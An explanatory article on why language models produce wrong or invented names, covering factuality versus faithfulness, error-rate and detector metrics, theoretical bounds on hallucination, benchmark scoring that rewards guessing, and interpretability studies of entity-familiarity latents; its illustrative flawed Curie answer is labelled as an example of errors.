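# Wrong and invented names in language model output: how they arise and how they are measured

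## What counts as a wrong entity

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. The text usually reads well, but some of the names in it are wrong. For example, a biography may give a real person the wrong birthplace, or a list of references may include an article that nobody wrote. These errors do harm partly because a precise name or date looks as if the writer has checked it.

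An *entity* is a specific person, place, organisation, date, publication, product or identifier named in a text. A *term* is a word or phrase for a general concept in a field, such as the name of a disease or a legal doctrine. An *entity error* is an entity or term in a model's text that is wrong, unsupported or non-existent. Researchers often call this a "hallucinated entity", though they use "hallucination" in several incompatible senses.

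Suppose a user pastes in a short note and asks a model for a few lines on the physicist Marie Curie. The note reads: "Marie Curie, native of Warsaw, born 1867. Discovered polonium and radium with her husband Pierre. Doctoral supervisor: Gabriel Lippmann. Died 1935." The note has a mistake of its own, since Curie died in 1934. The model writes:

> Marie Curie was born in Kraków in 1867 and studied in Paris, where Gabriel Lippard supervised her doctorate. She discovered polonium and radium with her husband Pierre. She coined the term radioactivity, received the Brussard–Lemoine Medal, and died in 1935.

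| Entity or term | Checked against the world | Checked against the note |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie, 1867, Pierre, polonium, radium | correct | supported |
| Kraków | wrong (Warsaw) | contradicted |
| Paris | correct | absent |
| Gabriel Lippard | wrong (Gabriel Lippmann) | contradicted |
| radioactivity | correct | absent |
| Brussard–Lemoine Medal | does not exist | absent |
| 1935 | wrong (1934) | supported |

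Kraków is a real entity used wrongly. Checking that the name exists won't catch the error, so a checker has to know the fact about Curie. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) give a real example in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. Given a BBC article on the London mayoral race, a summariser produced the phrase "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", though the article named Khan only as a likely candidate.

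"Gabriel Lippard" is a corrupted real name. Another summariser, given the same article, changed the candidate Zac Goldsmith's name to "Zac Goldwin". References can also be corrupted in this way. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes a real paper with corrupted details, such as the wrong authors or year, from a paper that does not exist.

The medal does not exist, which is harder to establish because no web page records the absence of a medal. Changing the name to Warsaw corrects the Curie sentence, but the claim about the medal has to be removed. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, had annotators sort the errors in answers from ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models. They used the label "entity" only where changing one name makes the sentence true, and "invented" for fabricated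 things. Entity errors made up 48% of the errors found and invented ones 14%.

The details about Paris and radioactivity are correct, but the note does not support them. In the mayoral example, one summary correctly dated the election to 2016, a year that does not appear in the article.

A study that counts only one of these kinds can miss most of the errors. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) had models label hospital discharge summaries with codes from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical concepts. When GPT-5.2 chose from a short list of retrieved codes, all of its codes existed, but only about 16% matched the reference labels.

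### Agreement with the world and agreement with a source

*Factuality* is a text's agreement with the world. *Faithfulness* is its agreement with the source it was given, whether or not that source is true. In the Curie answer, "1935" is faithful but false, and "Paris" is true but unfaithful. Of the answer's eleven entities and terms, four are factual errors (Kraków, Lippard, the medal and 1935) and five are unfaithful to the source (Kraków, Lippard, the medal, Paris and radioactivity).

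Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, labelled 2,838 entities in 800 machine-written summaries of BBC articles. The article supported 67.7% of them. Another 15.5% were missing from the article but true, 14.8% were missing and either false or unverifiable, and 1.9% appeared in the article but were used wrongly in the summary. About half of the entities from outside the article were therefore true. Maynez and colleagues had found that over 90% of the material from outside the article was wrong in summaries of articles from the same collection, but they tested other summarisers and marked any kind of text, not only entities, so both results can be correct.

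A model can also depart from a source because the source is false. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, built 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which fitted what models learn in training in one version and conflicted with it in the other. The task was only to summarise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the conflicting claim faithfully in 66.7% of cases, 32 percentage points less often than the fitting one. Some other models reversed the claim without notice. A checker that scored only factuality would mark those reversals as correct.

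Usage varies more than these two definitions suggest. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses "faithfulness" for agreement with the input in tasks such as translation, and for agreement with world knowledge in open-ended tasks such as writing a news article. The meaning of "hallucination" varies even more. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines it as inconsistency with the model's input or its training data. By that definition, a model that repeats a false date from its training data is not hallucinating. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) want to reserve the word for errors stated with confidence, which would exclude an error introduced with "I'm not sure, but maybe". Of the 91 papers they audited with the word in the title, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

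Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, show that whether an answer counts as wrong can depend on the reference used to check it. In their example, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summarisation would mark this as an error against the passage, while someone who studies question answering would accept it. They propose that every test specify what is taken as true and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

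### How a model produces a name

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. "Gabriel Lippard" might take three: "Gabriel", "Lipp" and "ard". At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. This is *next-token prediction*. A selection rule then picks one token, adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole name is the product of the probabilities of its tokens $t_1, \dots, t_k$:

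$$P(\text{name}\mid\text{context})=\prod_{i=1}^{k}P(t_i\mid\text{context},\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

This procedure does not check names against a list of people who exist. After "Gabriel Lipp", the token "mann" completes the name of Curie's actual supervisor and "ard" does not, but the procedure treats both as continuations with some probability. Born and colleagues contrast this with older medical coding systems, which select from a fixed list and so cannot output a code outside it.

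The probabilities come from training. In *pretraining*, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in a huge body of text. Later training uses example answers, and then comparisons or scores of the model's own answers, to make it behave as an assistant. This later training also affects how often the model gives an *abstention*, a response that declines to answer because the model lacks the knowledge, such as "I have no record of that medal". The term does not cover refusals on safety grounds, such as turning down a request for weapon instructions.

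Abstentions should be counted separately. Bang and colleagues asked models short questions drawn from Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer 83% of them, and GPT-4o declined 4%. When they did answer, the two models were wrong at similar rates, 48% for Llama and 45% for GPT-4o, but Llama answered only 9% of all the questions correctly, compared with 53% for GPT-4o.

Between input and output, each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers for it. These numbers are the model's internal *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as "this name is wrong", from the activations. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, use a very simple kind. It multiplies the activations $\mathbf{h}_i$ of token $i$ by learned weights $\mathbf{w}$, adds a constant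 $b$, and squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p_i=\sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h}_i+b)$$

An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because the mistake is often in just one of them. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong.

### Counting errors and scoring detectors

The *mention-level rate* is the share of mentioned entities that are wrong. The *response-level rate* is the share of responses that contain at least one wrong entity. Checked against real-world facts, the Curie answer has a mention-level rate of 4 in 11, or 36%, and counts as one wrong response at the response level. Long answers have more chances to include an error, so a model can have a low mention-level rate and still get at least one entity wrong in most of its responses.

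Two further numbers measure how well a detector flags suspect names. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are real errors, and *recall* is the share of real errors that it flags. Suppose a detector flags Kraków, Lippard and Paris in the Curie answer. Judged for factuality, Kraków and Lippard are errors but Paris is not, so precision is 2 in 3. The detector misses two other errors, the medal and 1935, so recall is 2 in 4.

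Many detectors give a score instead of a yes or no, and moving the threshold trades precision against recall. *AUROC* measures performance without a fixed threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random error above a random correct name; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Curie answer has four errors and seven correct names, which makes 28 pairs. A detector that scores the error higher in 21 of them has an AUROC of 0.75. Unlike precision, AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, so a detector with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms where errors are rare.

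### Where studies draw the line

Researchers disagree about which items to include when calculating the share of entities that are wrong. Cao and colleagues count people, places, dates and numbers. Obeso and colleagues add organisations and citations. In *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) include ordinary noun phrases and judge everything only against retrieved documents. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) separate terms ("nuclear chemistry") from entities (the conference "Computational Methods in Systems Biology"). In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) use the broadest definition, treating nearly every meaningful phrase in their HalluEntity dataset as an entity.

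The error rate for the Curie answer depends on which items are counted. If only people, places and dates count, three of seven are wrong, or 43%. If all eleven names and terms count, four are wrong, or 36%. If the eleven ordinary content words, such as "studied" and "doctorate", are added, the same four errors make up 18% of the total. Yeh and colleagues report the same effect in real biographies, where 15% of all their units were wrong but about 31% of the proper nouns were.

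Studies also differ in how they treat names that nobody can confirm or refute. Cao and colleagues label them false, and Obeso and colleagues count "insufficient information" as an error, while Mishra and colleagues put unverifiable statements in a separate class. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counts a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches find no matching publication and its details are verifiably fabricated. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, counts every reference that scores below 80 out of 100 in an automatic match against three databases as hallucinated. In a spot check of 75 references that failed the match, 8 were real.

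Rates based on different definitions therefore cannot be compared directly. A model with a rate of 15% in one study may well be less accurate than a model with 30% in another. Detector scores have the same problem because they depend on the unit of annotation. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, scored the same prediction against character, word, entity and sentence annotations and got scores from 0.27 to 1.00.

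Although the category is loose, entities are practical to work with because they have clear boundaries in the text and someone can look them up. The main alternative is the *atomic fact*, a short sentence carrying one piece of information, split off from a longer text so that it can be checked. "Curie was a native of Kraków" and "Curie was born in 1867" are two atomic facts from one clause. Splitting and rewording take time and lose the link to the exact words that the model wrote. A checker can test a name as soon as it appears, which is why Obeso and colleagues chose entities for detection during writing. They concede that the boundary blurs, since their annotation process sometimes marked whole phrases such as "at his residence in San Diego". Some falsehoods also contain no wrong name. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) gives annotators the example "Barack Obama is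 the wife of Michelle Obama", where both people exist and both names are spelled correctly, but the word "wife" is wrong.

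## Why training leaves many names poorly learned

Pretraining trains a model to predict text, which is predictable mostly because of recurring patterns such as spelling, grammar and the layout of a biography. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can give it reliably only if the date was in the training text and the model retained it. But models learn well that a date follows "was born on", so a model that has not learned the date still gives some dates a high enough probability to write one.

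### Facts missing from the training text

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They compare writing with a task that looks easier, telling valid statements from errors. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

Take a set of plausible statements, some valid (the set $\mathcal{V}$) and the rest errors ($\mathcal{E}$). Half the time, draw a valid statement as often as it occurs in the training distribution; the other half, draw an error at random. A classifier has to label each one. Any language model can do this job: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and an error otherwise. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ be the share of wrong labels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid?") and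 $\mathrm{err}$ the share of errors in what the model itself writes. Then

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta .$$

The proof considers the two ways the classifier can mislabel a statement. Suppose first that it accepts an error. The test draws that error with probability $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$, but the model writes it with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, which is more than twice as often. Now suppose the classifier rejects valid statements that make up some share of the training text. A model that matches the text gives about the same share of its probability to everything below the threshold. Valid statements can account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that probability, because there are at most $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest goes to errors. The term $\delta$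 is the difference between the two shares.

A model with a small $\delta$ is *calibrated* in a weak sense. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, since a model that gave too much probability to the statements above the threshold could lower its training loss just by scaling down their probabilities.

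For facts without a pattern, no classifier can beat chance on statements absent from its training, so errors depend on how often a question concerns an absent fact. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this, by showing that the share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once is close to the chance that the next item will be new. Kalai and colleagues therefore define the *singleton rate* $\mathrm{sr}$ as the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number $N$ of training examples. If ten training statements give Einstein's birthday six times, a local politician's twice and two private citizens' once each, the singleton rate is 2 in 10, because the two singletons are divided by the number of statements rather than the number of people.

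With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate on such facts satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\delta-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $m$ is the number of possible wrong answers to the question that has the fewest. A birthday has 364 wrong answers. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, the bound is $0.200-0.005-0.015=0.180$, so the model gets at least 18% of its birthday answers wrong. With only 10,000 examples the last term alone is 0.90, and the bound is empty. It is also empty for national capitals, which hardly ever appear just once, and models rarely get capitals wrong.

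Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound is nearly tight. In the same example, there is a calibrated model that errs at most 20.1% of the time. It memorises every date it has seen and picks dates at random for everyone else, so its mistakes are about people whose birthdays never appeared in training. The singletons only provide an estimate of how many such people there are.

The theorem assumes that correct answers are random and independent of one another. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats the unseen birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training ended, so no algorithm could have learned anything about them. Real names are rarely this random. A surname can suggest a birthplace, for example, and a model that learns such patterns can make fewer errors than the bound. The other simplifications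 probably make the bound too low. Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training text, a single way of writing each fact, and test questions from the same distribution as the training examples, and they expect more errors where these conditions fail.

The bound also applies only to models that have had no training beyond pretraining. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answers only what it can with a calculator and a database of answers, and otherwise replies "I don't know", would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated as a model of text, but an assistant doesn't need that kind of calibration.

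Giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination, though. The argument goes back to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which tied a calibrated model's hallucination rate to the share of facts seen once in training, in a setting without prompts or abstentions. *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) kept that setting but replaced calibration with a simpler property, the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. If that probability is above zero, the model hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. This is because true statements are very rare among plausible ones, and nothing in this setting distinguishes an unseen truth from an unseen falsehood. The calculator is an exception because its new statements follow a rule, and the setting excludes such rules. For names and dates that follow no rule,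 a model can avoid error only by repeating what it has read or declining to answer.

### Facts that were there but did not fit

The singleton argument does not easily explain why models often invent references. Authors publicise their work, so a paper's title turns up on web pages, in CVs and in other papers, and few titles should be singletons. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles.

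In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) offer a theory of why a model that has stored facts poorly would confidently invent things instead of leaving gaps. They assume that the training data contain every fact and that everything else counts as false. The model has limited memory and only has to tell facts from non-facts, a task known as membership testing.

A doorkeeper with a long guest list and a small notebook might write down only each guest's initials. He would then admit every guest, but also any stranger with matching initials. "Gabriel Lippard" could pass as Gabriel Lippmann, and the doorkeeper couldn't discover the mistake by checking his notebook.

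In the formal version, the model gives each statement a confidence between 0 and 1. Let $\mu_K$ be the distribution of confidence over facts and $\mu_N$ the distribution over non-facts. When facts are a tiny share of all plausible statements, the minimum memory per fact, in bits, is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_K\,\|\,\mu_N),$$

the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how much more common the facts' confidence values are among facts than among non-facts, on a logarithmic scale and averaged over the facts. Telling the two groups apart more sharply costs more memory.

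Guo and Li then ask which arrangement needs the least memory under the usual logarithmic loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. In the only such arrangement, all facts get the same high confidence $x^*$, a share $q^*$ of the non-facts also gets $x^*$, and all other non-facts get 0. This takes $\log_2(1/q^*)$ bits of memory per fact. Even when memory is short, no statement gets a middling confidence, because a non-fact saves memory only if it has the same score as the facts, and any other score above 0 adds loss without saving memory.

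With ten bits per fact, $q^*$ is $2^{-10}$, or one in 1,024. Even this small fraction matters because false statements vastly outnumber true ones. If there are 10,000 facts and ten billion plausible falsehoods, almost ten million falsehoods get the same confidence as the facts. No confidence threshold can remove them without removing the facts as well.

A memory designed to reject some facts could accept fewer falsehoods. By Guo and Li's formula for yes-or-no decisions, a system that rejected half of the facts would accept only about one in four million falsehoods with the same ten bits per fact. Accepting none would require unlimited memory or rejecting everything.

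The two problems have different remedies. More training text may lower the singleton rate, but it also gives a model of fixed size more to store. Extra memory or a database to consult would help in Guo and Li's setting, but neither would supply a birthday that nobody wrote down. Their argument also does not assume that a model must spread probability over unseen facts, because a model in their setting may treat everything unseen as false.

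Guo and Li tested the prediction on very small networks, with roughly 9,000 to 33,000 parameters, which had to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Some non-members did score as high as members, and false acceptances rose sharply when training put more weight on recognising members. The divergence between the two sets of scores was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the networks' error rates. Fine-tuning a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B, on 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or on real ISBNs (book identifiers) produced divergences 14–22% above the minimum. The results did not match the prediction perfectly, because the scores of both groups spread out instead of gathering at two points when training put little weight on members.

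Guo and Li argue that even large models with billions of parameters can be short of memory for rare names, because language and reasoning patterns lower the training loss more than isolated facts do and so take priority.

### Accuracy falls with rarity

Both theories fit the older observation that models are less accurate about rarely mentioned entities. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that a model's accuracy on a question rose strongly with the number of training documents that mentioned the relevant entity. Also in 2023, Mallen and colleagues, who built the PopQA test, found that models' memorised knowledge was reliable only for popular entities. Min and colleagues found that machine-written biographies were likewise less accurate for rarely mentioned people. The review *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that on rare topics models often write fluent falsehoods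 instead of expressing uncertainty.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put rarity and model size into one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change (about 1.2 million published works) to school dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works). An automatic service compared nearly 9,000 references with real records and scored each between 0 and 1. For 16 models of known size the scores followed

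$$\text{quality}=\sigma(1.48\log_{10}P+0.46\log_{10}S-5.19),$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, $S$ the number of works on the topic, and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the formula gives 0.81 on climate change and 0.35 on rural dropout prevention. Making a model ten times larger helps about as much as multiplying the literature on a topic by 1,600.

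Larger models also correctly cite papers that have fewer citations. The references that Llama 3.1 8B got right had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. But a large model can still do much worse on some topics than on others. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout prevention. The much smaller Llama 3.2 1B gave nine political science references, eight of which were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

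The formula explains 60% of the variation, but it cannot show that frequency causes recall because Smith and colleagues could not vary the training data. They also used the number of published works as a stand-in for frequency. Other researchers use page views instead, or ask about concepts that do not exist. One author co-founded the checking service, but the others validated it without him, and the service never passed a reference that human raters had judged fabricated. Rarity is not always the explanation, since the link with frequency is close to zero for invented medical codes.

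### Stored but not recalled

A model may answer wrongly about a rare name because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but could not retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two causes by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

To test storage, they gave the model the article's text up to the point where the key name appears, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question in that context. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article. Two followed the order of the original text, such as "Where did Oasis play their first gig?", and two reversed it, such as "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" A fact counted as stored if the model usually passed either storage test, and as known only if it usually answered all four questions correctly.

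GPT-5 and Gemini 3, among the strongest models tested, had stored 95–98% of the facts. Yet without written-out reasoning, such models failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Rarity had little effect on storage and a large one on recall:

| Gemini-3-Pro | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |

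In small models, the main problem was storage. The one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

When reasoning-trained models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. The questions needed no chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored. Results on reversed questions support the idea that the facts are stored, because models did worse on these questions when answering freely but no worse when the questions were multiple choice.

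The test exaggerates the gap between storage and knowledge, because it requires one success to count a fact as stored and four to count it as known. The comparison between rare and popular facts is more robust because the same rules apply to both. The rare facts are only relatively rare, though, since even an unpopular Wikipedia page belongs to a source that developers are likely to favour in training. The singleton argument is about facts such as a date that appeared only in an obituary or in the minutes of a town meeting, which may well be missing altogether.

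A model can also write the wrong name when it can correctly answer a question about the fact that rules that name out. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. One example describes a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as answers. The strong association between relativity and Einstein can outweigh the "not". Across 2,925 questions, error rates ran from 2.5% to 37% depending on the model and its reasoning setting, and many errors remained even when the model correctly answered a separate question about the deciding fact. Hu and colleagues attribute this to how often each association occurs in pretraining. Their proof makes the strong assumption that the prompt does not shift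 the balance between the two candidates, although the added fact is meant to shift it.

### Fine-tuning on new facts

Developers can try to fill gaps by *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. According to Kalai and colleagues, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on new information lowered the hallucination rate at first but later raised it. Calderon and colleagues cite the same work for a possible explanation, that new knowledge interferes with the model's use of what it learned in pretraining.

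Guo and Li, however, recommend fine-tuning on random facts, because it makes a model use more of its memory for them. Both views could be right, since Guo and Li measured only the facts they had trained the model on, while the worry about interference concerns everything else the model has learned.

### When guessing pays

Later training could also teach a model to say "I don't know" about rare names. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, it gets $p$ points on average for guessing, which is more than it gets for abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. Over 365 questions about unknown birthdays, a model that guesses scores on average one point more than a model that abstains.

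If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, a guess is worth $p-L(1-p)$, which is above zero only when

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

| Cost of a wrong answer | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above | Average score at a 60% chance | Average score for a random birthday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | −0.99 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | −2.99 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −8.97 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scale may still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer with invented details. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. However, o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

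Kalai and colleagues want test questions to state the penalty for errors, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and hold back when there is one. They tried this on SimpleQA with four models and a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring the safeguard looked harmful because it lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, although it also cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14%. When the question stated a penalty of one point per error, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30 and helped the other three models too. When the stated penalty was zero, Kalai and colleagues used a different method, picking the better of two answers, which also helped slightly. At penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

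These results show which system a developer would choose under each scoring rule, but not whether past scoring made today's models guess. Testing that would require comparing otherwise identical models trained under different rules. OpenAI acknowledges in its web summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, but argues that they encourage guessing.

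Another objection is that people rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be, so a model that behaves well under stated penalties may still guess in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues accept this as an advantage of tests without stated penalties. They also argue that web search will not eliminate the problem, because a search sometimes finds nothing, and ordinary scoring still rewards guessing in those cases.

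The theory's categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" fit short questions better than long answers. In a biography, it is often sensible to leave out a doubtful birthplace and write the rest. The theory counts any response containing a falsehood as one error, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is entirely invented.

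## How a model registers an unfamiliar name and answers anyway

Chatbots decline to answer some questions about people and films they have no information on, so their activations probably carry some sign of whether a name is familiar. Several groups have looked for that sign, and for its effect on the answer, by reading and altering activations between the name and the first word of the reply. In small and medium-sized models, the sign is easy to find, but its effect on the answer is much harder to determine.

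### Directions for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They had Google's Gemma 2 models complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. These labels are rough, because a model can guess the director of a film it has no information on, or fail on the few attributes tested even though it has learned others.

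They then compared the activations at the last token of each name, where the model has processed the whole name. Raw activations are hard to interpret because each number usually helps to represent many unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites them in a more legible form. It turns the list of activations $\mathbf{x}$ into a much longer list of numbers $a_1, a_2, \dots$, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the original from the few that remain:

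$$\mathbf{x}\approx\mathbf{b}+\sum_j a_j\,\mathbf{d}_j .$$

Its training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activations and the number of non-zero entries. The result describes the activations with a few entries, much as sheet music describes a piano chord's complicated sound wave by listing the few keys pressed. Each entry $a_j$ is a *latent*, and $\mathbf{d}_j$ is its *direction*, the pattern it contributes to the activations. Many latents are active only on text about one recognisable subject.

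For each latent, Ferrando and colleagues measured the share of known names and the share of unknown names on which it was active. Its *separation score* for unknown names is the difference:

$$s^{\text{unknown}}=f^{\text{unknown}}-f^{\text{known}} .$$

A latent active on 70% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.65. In the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rose until about the ninth layer, then levelled off. To find latents that worked for every type of entity, the researchers ranked them by their worst score across the four types, leaving out any that were often active on ordinary text. The top latent for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", while the top latent for known names responded to Michael Jordan, "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine".

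A latent can track familiarity without affecting the answer, so the next test was *steering*, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$\mathbf{x}^{\text{new}}=\mathbf{x}+\alpha\,\mathbf{d}_j .$$

Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-name direction made the model abstain on nearly all of them, while adding the known-name direction made it abstain slightly less often. The unaltered model abstained when asked about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but it made up an answer when the known-name direction was added. Removing the unknown-name direction from every weight matrix that could write it made abstention much rarer. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

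The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before it was fine-tuned as an assistant, yet the directions they found changed how often the chat model abstained. Ferrando and colleagues infer that fine-tuning taught the model to abstain partly by reusing a recognition mechanism from pretraining.

The directions also affected how the model looked up facts. *Attention heads* are the components that move information between tokens. Early heads gather the pieces of a name at its last token, and later heads copy an attribute, such as a film's director, from there to the place where the answer begins. These later heads gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction lowered this weight, even for a famous name, and adding the known-name direction raised it. An unfamiliar name may therefore weaken fact retrieval and also prompt the model to abstain.

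Asking a model directly whether it knows an entity is less informative. When asked "Are you sure you know the movie...?", Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities.

### Whether the model relies on these directions

Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as long as the activations. Vectors this long can produce activations that never occur on ordinary prompts, so the model's response may reveal little about how it normally works.

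Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this on the two published latents. They replicated the original results. The known-name latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-name latent did so with an AUROC of 0.745. Strong steering raised abstention on 400 questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%. But setting the unknown-name latent near the top of its natural range raised abstention by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting it at the same token to the level that strong steering reaches, above any value they observed on unedited prompts, raised abstention by 12 points.

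They also swapped natural values between questions. Gemma 2 2B abstained 27.7 points more often on questions about unknown entities than on 148 matching questions about known ones. If a latent carried this difference, copying its value from an unknown-entity question into the matching known-entity question should make the model abstain about as often on both. Che and Li measured the share of the difference that the copied value transferred:

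$$\rho_{\text{install}}=\frac{\text{abstention with the copied value}-\text{abstention without it}}{\text{natural difference in abstention}} .$$

The share was 0.12 for the unknown-name latent and 0.05 for the known-name latent, or about 3 points and 1 point of abstention. Copying values the other way removed 0.07 of the difference for the unknown-name latent and 0.20 for the known-name latent. None of the four effects was clearly distinguishable from zero.

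The known-name latent did no better at explaining correct answers. Over 500 pairs, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when a question used an entity's common name instead of a rare alias, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" instead of "BFP4F". Copying all the activations at the name's last token recovered nearly all of this gain, while copying only the known-name latent recovered none.

Familiarity may still matter, and the problem may lie with the individual latents. Che and Li repeated the swaps with a broader direction, the average difference between activations on known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying its value transferred 89% of the difference in abstention, but removing it eliminated only 7%, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information and make up for the loss. In Gemma 2 2B, copying transferred 27% and removal eliminated 61%. So the published latents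 are good indicators of familiarity and can control abstention when their values are changed by a large amount, but in ordinary use the model seems to depend mostly on something else.

Signs of familiarity appear in many parts of a model. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) compares six ways of telling real entities from fake ones, including a single neuron and the length of the vector that represents a token before the first layer. That vector is shorter for unknown entities, possibly because their names contain rarer tokens. According to Che and Li, the same work found that the direction for detecting an invented entity can differ from the direction for steering the model to abstain.

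### A default "can't answer" signal

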